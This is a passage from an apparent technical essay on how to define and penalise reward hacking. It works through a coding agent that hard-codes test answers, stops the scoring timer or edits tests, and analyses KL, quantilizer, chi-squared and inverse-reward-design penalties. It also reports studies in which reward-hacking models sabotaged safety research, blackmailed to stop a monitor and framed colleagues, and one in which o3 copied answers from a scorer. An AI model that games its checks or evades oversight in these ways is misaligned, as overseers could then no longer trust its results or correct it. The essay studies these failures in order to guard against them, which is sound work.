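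The rarity definition does not count the excuse as an exploit, because such excuses were common in human play. But the excuse was false, and nothing suggests that the developers planned it. A defender of the rarity definition could make p describe the circumstances as well as the words, since apologizing for a message that really arrived late differs from apologizing for one that the player read and ignored. However, a record of past games contains the messages but doesn't show which apologies were true.

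People may also disagree about whether to reject the excuse. Deception is part of Diplomacy, so an opponent might admire a well-timed lie, but someone who wanted an honest negotiator would object. The leaked scenario name in *CausalGame* is a clearer example of the same combination, if p describes the models' own reports. Many reports repeated the name, and the designers neither expected nor wanted them to.

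### Common and anticipated

Padding is the hardest case for both the rarity and surprise definitions, because neither counts it as an exploit if an earlier chatbot already pads its replies and its designers know this. Flattery can be just as common and familiar. If raters prefer replies that praise their work, training on their ratings rewards praise regardless of the work's quality. A student may enjoy hearing that an essay is excellent until they learn that the chatbot says this about every essay.

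A defender of the rarity definition can draw p from concise, candid writers instead of from the earlier chatbot. Padding and flattery then become rare, and the definition gives the right answer. This choice of data may be sensible, but the designers have to know that padding and flattery are bad to make it. The surprise definition can't be repaired in a similar way, because the designers would have to forget a known problem, which would make their forecast worse. Its defender has to treat padding and flattery as a different kind of defect from an edge case.

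An ordinary boat that finishes the race is common, anticipated and accepted, and no definition counts it as an exploit.

The table does not show how often each combination occurs. If most rare, high-scoring behaviour in some environment is bad, rarity may work well there even though it fails on Move 37. But several of the repairs rely on a judgement about what is acceptable, made when choosing whom p describes, updating p or deciding which surprises to count.

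### An example with five outcomes

The disagreement is easier to measure in a small, invented example. A coding agent must speed up a function. U is the speed-up that an automatic scoring program measures, and V is what the result is worth to the people who asked for it, on the same scale. The agent can do one of five things:

- A: rewrite the function in an ordinary way, which makes it three times as fast.
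- B: hard-code the answers to the visible tests, so that the program looks up each answer instead of calculating it.
- C: invent a new algorithm that is eight times as fast.
- D: stop the timer that the scoring program uses.
- E: edit the test file so that the tests become trivial.

The base distribution p comes from an earlier version of the agent, which hard-coded answers (B) in 19% of its attempts. The designers never noticed this, so they assign it only 1% in their forecast q. But they have read about agents that edit test files (E), so they assign that 19%, although the earlier agent did it in only 1% of its attempts. People who understood the outcomes would accept A and C and reject B, D and E.

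| Outcome | p | q | U | V | Verdict | Exploit under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary rewrite | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3 | 3 | Accept | No definition |
| B: hard-coded answers | 0.19 | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | Reject | Surprise, disapproval |
| C: new algorithm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8 | 8 | Accept | Rarity, surprise |
| D: stopped timer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | Reject | All three |
| E: edited tests | 0.01 | 0.19 | 9 | 0 | Reject | Rarity, disapproval |

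In the last column, an outcome counts as rare if p is at most 0.05 and as unforeseen if q is at most 0.05. The designers' surprise is 0.36 bits for A, 2.4 bits for E and 6.6 bits for each of the others. Every outcome except A scores higher than the ordinary rewrite the designers had in mind, so an optimiser could favour any of those four.

Each definition counts three outcomes as exploits, but no two definitions count the same three. D is the only outcome that is an exploit under all three definitions, as the boat is. C corresponds to Move 37. E resembles the program that quits before its tests run, since the designers expected it, and B resembles the leaked name in *CausalGame*.

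Changing the cutoffs doesn't remove the disagreement. If the designers raise both to 0.2, the rarity and surprise definitions each count B, C, D and E as exploits. This catches all three cheats but also rules out the new algorithm, leaving only the ordinary rewrite. No cutoff can separate C from D, because they have the same p and the same q.

Without any penalty, an optimiser that maximises U picks D. This raises U from the earlier agent's average of 3.56 to 10 and lowers V from an average of 2.42 to 0.

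### Why people run the definitions together

The words people use for unusual behaviour may lead them to confuse frequency with approval. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 subjects, such as hours of television watched per day. They asked each person for either the average, the ideal or the normal amount. If "normal" were purely statistical, the normal amount should have matched the average.

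| Subject | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Lies told per week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Middle school students bullied | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |

For 14 of the 20 subjects, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. For a few others it lay outside that range, and the bullying figure shows that the ideal can have very little influence. Across all the subjects, however, the average and the ideal together predicted the normal amount better than the average did alone.

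These answers could reflect what people had already learned about television or exams, so Bear and Knobe also invented a hunting tool called a stagnar. They showed people pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. The researchers varied both the average length and the length that earned an A. When people then adjusted a picture to show a "normal" stagnar, both lengths influenced the result. Another group adjusted it to show an "average" stagnar, and their answers did not move towards the A-grade length, so the first group hadn't simply misremembered the lengths.

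Neither experiment used the term "edge case", but the findings suggest how people could confuse the definitions. Exam cheating, like padding, is common, known and disapproved of. People put its average rate at 35% but its normal rate at only 16%, so they seem to treat some of the cheating as abnormal because it is wrong. An engineer who asks reviewers to flag "abnormal" behaviour may therefore get labels that mix rarity with disapproval in unknown proportions. Asking separately how common a behaviour is and whether it is acceptable should avoid much of this, since people gave very different answers about averages and ideals. In *The Average Isn’t Normal*, Knobe (2022) argues that people's ordinary idea of normality already includes values, so the purely statistical notion is the one that needs explaining.

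### The same hack with and without permission

People can also approve of a behaviour in one setting and disapprove of it in another. Editing a saved chess game, for example, is cheating in a tournament but not in a programmer's test. Experiments on language models suggest that this difference in approval can affect what a model learns from the behaviour.

One of them was *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe its method in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about reward hacks, either in a prompt or through additional training documents, then trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that had loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also behaved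 badly in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, they sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. According to Jose and Stastny, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned, and the technique prevented this misalignment more reliably than the other remedies tested.

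Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on their 103 programming problems. In one condition, the prompt only described the hacks, and in another it added that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They measured misalignment with ten scores, eight from conversations that an automated auditor held with the model and two from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. The models that hacked without permission became more misaligned, while those that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

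In both conditions, the hacks were equally rare in ordinary programming and the researchers expected them. The conditions differed in whether the people who set the task accepted the hacks. Stated approval can therefore explain the difference in what the models learned, but rarity and designer surprise can't. Although the approval stated in the prompt isn't a full reflective verdict, it matched what the researchers wanted here, because they needed the model to hack.

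The effect does not appear everywhere. Golechha and colleagues repeated the original experiment with four open models, which usually learned to hack but varied greatly in how misaligned they became. In one of the most affected models, misalignment reached 65% on the scenario about framing a colleague but only 2.5% to 5.5% on the other three tests reported. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha's team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. A prompt can prevent misalignment only where hacking would otherwise cause it, so the two results may be compatible.

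Developers would find it convenient to teach a model once that reward hacking is acceptable in training, instead of changing every prompt. Jose and Stastny tested this by generating about 56,000 synthetic documents and training the model on them before the programming tasks. Some were articles explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults. This seemed to work at first, as the model described reward hacking favourably, kept doing so when someone argued against it, and gave its own hacks better ratings than the original model did.

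After the programming tasks, however, the reassured model was more misaligned than models that had received no reassurance. The four runs with the reassuring documents had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five ordinary runs scored from 0.25 to 0.36. The p-value of 0.008 is the lowest the test could give with so few runs. Part of the gap existed before the tasks, because the documents alone made the model more likely to interfere with the monitoring system. But the gap remained when the researchers left out the monitoring scenario.

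Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents would have had to override a connection between reward hacking and bad behaviour that the model had learned from a far larger body of text. The documents may even have strengthened that connection. To check whether such documents can influence later learning at all, the researchers wrote another 19,000 that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not seem to make. After the model trained on these documents learned to hack, it did judge actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. More training, or documents about the specific hacks, might override the older connection. But in this experiment, the model's favourable answers about reward hacking did not predict how it would behave after being rewarded for it.

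## Penalties for rare behaviour

The simplest way to turn rarity into a penalty is to subtract more from U as an outcome becomes less probable under the base distribution. The optimiser then maximises

U(x) − λ·log(1/p(x))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the logarithm is natural. In the example of the coding agent, the ordinary rewrite (A) made up 78% of the earlier agent's attempts, so its penalty is 0.25λ. Hard-coded answers (B) cost 1.66λ. The new algorithm (C), the stopped timer (D) and the edited tests (E) each had a probability of 1%, so each costs 4.61λ.

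With a weak penalty, the optimiser still picks D. It switches to A when λ exceeds about 1.61, the point at which 10 − 4.61λ falls below 3 − 0.25λ. It never picks B, because A overtakes D at a lower λ than B does. A penalty above 1.61 therefore stops every cheat and raises V from the earlier agent's average of 2.42 to 3.

But no value of λ makes the optimiser pick C, the algorithm worth 8, because C has the same penalty as D and scores two points less. As λ increases, the optimiser switches from a cheat worth nothing to a rewrite worth 3.

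The penalty also works here only because the earlier agent's most common behaviour was honest. Suppose it had hard-coded answers in 40% of its attempts and written ordinary code in 57%. The optimiser would then pick B for every λ between 1.36 and 5.65, so designers who tried λ = 2 and then λ = 5 would get an agent that always hard-codes its answers.

When outcomes vary continuously, p(x) is a density, so the penalty depends on how the outcomes are described, as it did for the crates. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies a further problem with continuous actions. If a system picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations, its possible losses have no limit. The demonstrations give any exact action a probability of zero, so they provide no information about how bad that action might be.

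### KL regularisation

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually penalise the whole distribution of behaviour. With π again standing for the optimised system's behaviour, they maximise

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖p), where KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/p(x))

and β is the usual letter for the strength of this penalty. The KL divergence is zero when π and p are the same and grows as π favours outcomes that p makes improbable. It equals the average of log(1/p) over the system's behaviour, minus the entropy of π. KL regularisation is therefore the earlier penalty with a bonus for variety, and the bonus stops the system from settling on a single outcome.

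A short rearrangement gives the best π. Define

π*(x) = p(x)·exp(U(x)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of this definition and substituting for U turns the objective into

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π = π*. Training thus multiplies each outcome's base probability by a factor that depends only on its score.

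| β | Chance of a rejected outcome | Chance of C | Mean U | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.21 | 0.010 | 3.56 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.023 | 4.02 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.062 | 5.65 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.079 | 8.96 | 0.76 |

At β = 2, the agent cheats more than half the time, although a penalty of the same strength on single outcomes would have made it choose A every time. KL regularisation makes the new algorithm (C) about six times as likely as it was for the earlier agent, but it makes the stopped timer (D) about 17 times as likely.

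Mean V falls even under the strongest penalty in the table. As designers begin to relax the penalty, mean V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under p, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Here the covariance is −0.96, because hard-coding is common, scores better than an ordinary rewrite and is worth nothing, so optimising U lowers this agent's mean V from the start.

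### Whether reasoning models still have a KL penalty

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of tests, provides the score. Published methods differ on whether to add a KL term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO, which was used to train DeepSeek-R1, as the dominant algorithm. GRPO's objective includes a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. In 2025, some researchers proposed dropping the penalty because they considered it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes the term as commonly added, while *ReLaX* (2025) omits it from the training objective. Companies with closed models publish less about their training, so their practice is harder to establish.

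*ReLaX* also says that automatic checks avoid the reward hacking found in training on human preferences. These checks do remove a rater's biases, but models can still exploit them. o3 copied the answer from a scoring program, and the models that Jose and Stastny trained learned to quit before the tests ran.

The KL term has a different effect when the score is pass or fail. Every passing answer has the same U, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and honest and dishonest passes keep the ratio they had in the base model. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the base distribution restricted to passing answers. Without a KL term, a model that always passes honestly and one that always passes by cheating both get a perfect score, so the objective doesn't favour either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends thinking of KL regularisation mainly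 as matching a target distribution.

Keeping the base model's ratio of honest passes to cheating ones helps only if that ratio was good. Suppose that, on a hard problem, the base model passes honestly in 0.1% of its attempts and passes by cheating in 1%. Both are rare, but cheats make up ten of every eleven passes. A model trained to pass almost every time under this penalty would cheat about 91% of the time.

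### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which directly limits how much each outcome's probability can increase. It ranks outcomes by U, keeps the highest-ranked outcomes that together have probability k under p, and samples from them in proportion to p. With k = 0.1, it chooses at random from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary behaviour. At k = 1 it imitates p, and as k approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to outcomes that p allows.

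MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's main result, which is that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof is short. Sampling from the top fraction k divides the probability of each outcome in it by k, and outcomes below it get zero. An outcome that straddles the cutoff gets only the remaining probability, which is no more than p(x)/k. So π(x) ≤ p(x)/k for every outcome, and for any cost c(x) that is never negative,

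E_π[c] = Σ π(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/k)·Σ p(x)·c(x) = E_p[c]/k

The designers need only believe that ordinary behaviour seldom causes the harm, even if they don't know what the harm is. The quantilizer also has the highest mean U of any rule that keeps π(x) at or below p(x)/k, because it raises the probabilities of the best-scoring outcomes to that limit and drops the rest.

In the coding example, if the cost is 1 for an outcome that people would reject and 0 otherwise, the earlier agent's expected cost is 0.21. With k = 0.1, the quantilizer picks C, D and E 10% of the time each and B the other 70%. People would reject 90% of its choices. The bound allows an expected cost of up to 2.1, but the expected cost here is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit it.

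Suppose the earlier agent had written ordinary code in every attempt where it hard-coded answers. The same quantilizer then picks A 70% of the time and a cheat only 20% of the time. The base cost is 0.02, so the bound is 0.2, which the quantilizer reaches exactly. But its mean V is 2.90, slightly below the 2.99 its designers would get by imitating the earlier agent.

Ordinary quantilizers also do badly over repeated decisions, as Taylor showed. If each decision can make a choice ten times as probable, six decisions can make a particular sequence a million times as probable. There is then no useful bound on the probability of a disaster that takes six unusual choices in a row and that the base policy causes in one run in a million. Designers can restore the bound by ranking whole runs instead of single decisions, but they need a base distribution of whole runs to do so.

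Quantilizers are less vulnerable to an old objection to systems that accept any good enough plan, which is that such a system might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would certainly meet the threshold. If only one ordinary plan in a million involves building a maximiser, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan with probability at most one in 100,000.

Carey found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee on V if U may overstate V by any amount but can understate it only by a limited amount. If U may understate V without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either maximising U or imitating the base gives a better guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Each result also assumes that U does not overstate V by much on average in the demonstrations, so a teacher may forget to mention a rule but should not routinely break it.

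Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a misleading score. A car stuck between two hills earned points for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the finish. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, when it was supposed to travel without falling. A pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring recorded games.

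The quantilizers outperformed the systems trained to maximise the score in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the car game and in pinball. In the hopping game, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of runs did much better than plain imitation, while those that used larger fractions gained little. Only pinball met the conditions for Carey's guarantee, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilizers would work best. This may be partly because a trained network only approximates the top fraction, and learns it from a limited sample. The pinball data had 380 games, so the top tenth contained 38.

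### Losing rare good solutions

Quantilizers can use a new solution only if the base distribution sometimes produces it. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a system that samples many times from a model of human behaviour and returns the best result. A single sample is very unlikely to be a plan to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Taking more samples makes both more likely. The post concludes that a quantilizer becomes more capable than the underlying model only by becoming more dangerous.

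In the coding example, C is as rare as D and E and scores less than either. A quantilizer that includes all of C must therefore include both cheats. Its best chance of choosing C is one in three, at k = 0.03. This gives a mean V of 2.67, a little better than the earlier agent's 2.42, because the new algorithm is worth so much. But the mean V is 0 at k = 0.02 and 0.8 at k = 0.1. To pick 0.03, the designers would have to know that the outcome with the third-highest score has the highest value.

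One reader of the post replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, not to improve on the generative model. On this view, the trade-off between power and safety matters less than whether the base distribution is safe. That fits the coding example, where hard-coding does more damage to the 0.1-quantilizer than the three rare outcomes do.

### Penalties based on correlation

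Instead of a safe base distribution, Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that U and V have a positive correlation r under the base policy. They prove that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence can then prevent reward hacking, in their sense of a V below the base policy's. The divergence is

χ² = Σ (π(x) − p(x))²/p(x)

To see how the proof works, rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under p, and call the results u and v. Then split the proxy into two parts:

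u = r·v + w

The first part of the score follows V, and the second, w, is the rest. Under p, w has mean 0, variance 1 − r² and no correlation with v. An optimiser can raise u by raising v, which the designers want, or by raising w, which has no benefit.

The divergence limits how much of the gain can come from w. Since w averages 0 under p, its average under π is Σ (π(x) − p(x))·w(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this sum is at most the standard deviation of w under p multiplied by √χ². Therefore E_π[w] ≤ √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives

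E_π[v] ≥ (1/r)·(E_π[u] − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

If the right-hand side is positive, V is higher than under the base policy. Designers can raise the right-hand side by maximising U − λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of U. A proxy that tracks V more closely therefore needs a weaker penalty.

In the original coding example, the covariance is −0.96 and r is −0.57, so the premise fails. Dividing by a negative r also reverses the inequality, so any policy whose penalised score exceeds the earlier agent's mean U is guaranteed to have a lower V than that agent.

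If each of the three cheats falls to 0.1% and the ordinary rewrite makes up the difference, the covariance becomes +0.20, the correlation 0.67 and λ 0.43. Maximising the penalised score then gives the new algorithm a probability of 77% and raises mean V from 3.04 to 6.15. No earlier penalty made such good use of C. The cheats still rise from 0.3% of attempts to 23%, because the guarantee applies only to mean V, and one very good outcome can offset several worthless ones.

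This success also depends on the new algorithm being ten times as common as each cheat. If C also falls to 0.1%, the covariance drops to −0.02 and the guarantee disappears. Cheats therefore have to be rare compared with good outcomes that score well, not just rare overall.

Even when r is positive, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy would raise both U and V, but no policy makes the lower bound positive. In such a case, a designer who follows the bound stays with the base policy and so avoids reward hacking.

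### Penalising states as well as actions

The chi-squared penalty penalizes outcomes that the base policy rarely produces more heavily than the usual KL penalty does. If π makes an outcome 100 times as probable as p does, KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, which is 4.6, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot trained with a KL penalty drifts into nonsense, while one trained with a chi-squared penalty keeps writing text like the original model's.

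They also apply the penalty to a policy's occupancy measure, the weighted count of states and actions that exposed the insulin controller. That controller's smaller doses would barely increase a penalty on actions alone. This weakness is general. They prove that for almost any penalty on the divergence between action distributions, there is an environment in which some policy has a higher penalised score than the base policy but a lower V. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

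Occupancy is harder to compute because there is no explicit formula for how often a policy will reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the optimised policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio between the two distributions, which is enough to compute the penalty.

They tested the method on traffic, insulin and chatbots, and on two further simulators. In one, a policy sets the level of lockdown during a pandemic, and U leaves out the political cost. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn points by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table shows the median V over five runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands.

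| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by optimising U alone. In the insulin task, the KL penalty on actions did no better than the base policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on V would have. In the pandemic simulator, the occupancy penalty achieved only about a tenth of that improvement. For chatbots, V was a larger reward model used as a substitute for human judgement, and the researchers did not train on it directly because enough optimisation could exploit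 that model too.

These figures overstate how well all of the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength λ that gave the best V for each one. Designers who cannot measure V would have to choose λ some other way.

### Planning for the worst proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng address some of this uncertainty in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every possible V that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and choose the policy that does best against the least favourable one. This amounts to splitting v instead of u, into r·u and a remainder that has no correlation with u. The result is

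E_π[v] ≥ r·E_π[u] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[u]²)

Part of the change from p to π is a shift towards higher scores, and r already determines how that shift affects V. Subtracting E_π[u]² removes that shift from the penalty, leaving only the part of the change that could hide a loss. For the policy that chose C 77% of the time in the modified coding example, Laidlaw's bound guarantees a mean V of at least about 4.8, and the newer bound guarantees at least about 5.9. The true mean is 6.15.

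Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method often failed to enforce its penalty. Its policies still entered states that the base policy never visited, where the worst possible V has no lower limit. The network that should have detected those states had received too little training, and longer training greatly reduced the problem. The new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one across the test environments. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, however, the network detected no unvisited states for any policy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

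Designers still have to supply r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return, choosing values of r from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They say there is no principled way to choose r. If designers assume a correlation of 0.7 but hard-coding has made the real one negative, the true V is not among the possibilities the method covers.

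### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail even when bad outcomes are extremely rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy reward U as the true utility V plus an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become improbable under the base distribution. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of t.

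Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises mean U by at least 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead produces errors above a million, once in 100,000 outputs, also raises mean U by at least 10, but at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. By producing larger errors more rarely, a policy can raise mean U by any amount with almost no penalty.

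If the chance of an error above t is instead e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the same two policies both have a KL divergence of about 10. The rarer errors are now so improbable that favouring them no longer gives a lower divergence.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves normally almost all the time, so its V stays about the same as the base policy's even though U can grow without limit. The formula for π* shows the same failure, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

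A chi-squared penalty is more robust here. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, mean U can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of U under p. If that standard deviation is finite, no policy can raise its score much with only a tiny divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, and so light-tailed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, whereas the exploit in their theorem gains a large reward with little KL divergence.

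Their search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. They point out that the policies in their theorem are not the only ones with high scores, so training might not find them. A bounded score, such as a pass/fail check, rules those policies out completely. But clipping a score can create a new error. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards gets the same reward for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

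Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the error is also independent of V. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises V without limit when both conditions hold and V has no upper limit. But earlier experiments found that V eventually falls when developers optimise a reward model too far, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on V. In the coding example, no error exceeds 10, yet the KL penalty still lowers V because all the errors are on outcomes with no value.

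### Checking the base distribution

The guarantees for quantilizers and chi-squared penalties are useful only if bad behaviour is rare in the base distribution. Designers can test this by reviewing a random sample of base behaviour before they optimise. If they want a 0.1-quantilizer to cheat at most 1% of the time, at most 0.1% of base attempts can be cheats. To be 95% confident of that, they need to review about 3,000 attempts and find no cheats.

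The coding agent's predecessor should fail such a review quickly, since the chance that 20 of its attempts contain no cheat is below 1%. But the reviewers have to recognise hard-coded answers. The designers never noticed that the predecessor hard-codes answers, so they would estimate that it cheats in 2% of attempts instead of 21%. They would then calculate that the quantilizer cheats at most 20% of the time, when it would actually cheat 90% of the time.

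## Penalties for departing from what designers expect

Designers who don't trust the base distribution can compare a system's behaviour with their own expectations instead. The simplest penalty replaces p with the designers' forecast q, so that the optimiser maximises U − λ·log(1/q). This forecast is hard to get because nobody can write down a probability for every plan a robot might follow. Explicable planning gets round this by using people's beliefs about the robot to infer which plans they would expect, while inverse reward design infers the designers' goals from the objective they chose.

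### Explicable planning

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, imagine a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan, but a person who doesn't know about the trouble would not expect it. Zhang and colleagues propose that the robot minimise

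cost(x) + λ·d(x, e)

where x is the robot's plan, e is the plan that the person expects, and d is the distance between them. A plan is explicable if this distance is small.

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) derive e from the person's model of the robot, which lists the actions the person thinks the robot can take, along with what each one requires, what it changes and its cost. The expected plans are those that reach the goal at the lowest cost under this model, and the penalty depends on the distance to the nearest of them. The robot still needs an accurate model of itself, because an expected plan may be impossible for it or have far too high a cost.

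The distance combines three measures. If A and B are the sets of actions in two plans, the action distance is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The action distance between two plans is 0 if they use the same actions in any order and 1 if they share none. The causal-link distance applies the same formula to pairs of successive actions in which one produces a condition that the next requires. The state distance compares the states that the plans reach at each step. For example, drivers expect a car to signal before it changes lanes. A car that changes lanes and then signals uses the same actions, so its action distance from the expected plan is 0, but its state differs from the expected car's at every step except the last.

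To learn how these measures relate to people's judgements, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 40 plans for a simulated self-driving car and showed them to 20 licensed drivers. The drivers marked each action as explicable or not, and a plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. The researchers fitted regression models to predict the score from the three distances. The best, a random forest, had an R² of 0.90, compared with 0.54 for ridge regression.

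The planner used these predictions to search for explicable plans within a cost limit. On all 13 new problems, ten test subjects gave the planner's choice a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan. The planner's choice had a higher cost in seven of the 13. In a second experiment, the explicable plans had a delivery robot carry drinks and electronic devices on separate trips, so that a spill could not ruin a device. All of these plans had higher costs than the lowest-cost ones.

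The results may depend as much on what people approve of as on what they expect. The researchers built the drivers' model of the car from a questionnaire about what the car should do. All 20 drivers said it should signal before changing lanes, although they had presumably seen many drivers who don't. For the delivery robot, an expert assigned a higher cost to carrying a cup and a device together because of the risk of damage. As with the "normal" amount of television, people's expectations partly reflected what they thought was right.

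Both the action distance and the score can also miss a serious exploit if the rest of the plan is ordinary. Suppose people expect a coding agent to take ten particular actions. An agent that takes all ten and also stops the timer has an action distance of only 0.09, and its plan is 91% explicable even if raters object to the extra action. An agent that invents a new algorithm might take five of the expected actions and replace the other five, giving it a distance of 0.67, about seven times the penalty for stopping the timer.

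### Inverse reward design

Explicable planning assumes that people have expectations about the situation the robot is in. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses situations that the designers never imagined. Designers choose an objective with certain environments in mind, so their choice is evidence of what they wanted in those environments but may be no evidence of what they want in others.

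In their model, a list of features φ describes each route a robot might take, such as how many cells of grass it crosses. The designer's objective U is a weighted sum of the features with weights w̃, and the intended value V is a weighted sum with unknown weights w. Let f(w̃) be the average features of the routes a robot takes in the training environment when it optimises w̃. The likelihood of the designer's choice is

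P(w̃ | w) = exp(b·w·f(w̃)) / Z(w)

where b measures how reliably the designer chooses well, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective the designer could have chosen. A designer is thus likely to choose an objective if it produces behaviour with a high V in training. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible w after the robot takes the choice into account:

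P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(b·w·f(w̃)) / Z(w)

Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation because it requires a plan for every alternative objective. One approximation treats the designer's choice as b demonstrations of the behaviour that the objective produces in training.

Averaging V over the posterior would discard the uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a risk-averse planner. It draws a sample of possible weights and picks the route whose worst value under any of them is highest:

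choose the route that maximises min over sampled w of w·φ(route)

The worst case depends on where zero reward is set. If the features are measured relative to one option, that option is worth 0 under every w, and the planner keeps it unless an alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average features of the training behaviour. A very uncertain robot then defaults to behaviour like what its designer had in mind.

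### Lavaland

The method was tested in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map is lava, which she forgot to consider.

In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for lava. No training route crosses lava, so the lava entry in f(w̃) is zero whichever objective Alice chooses, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the features independently, Alice's choice doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive through the lava. The risk-averse robot drives around it because its sample includes weights under which lava is terrible.

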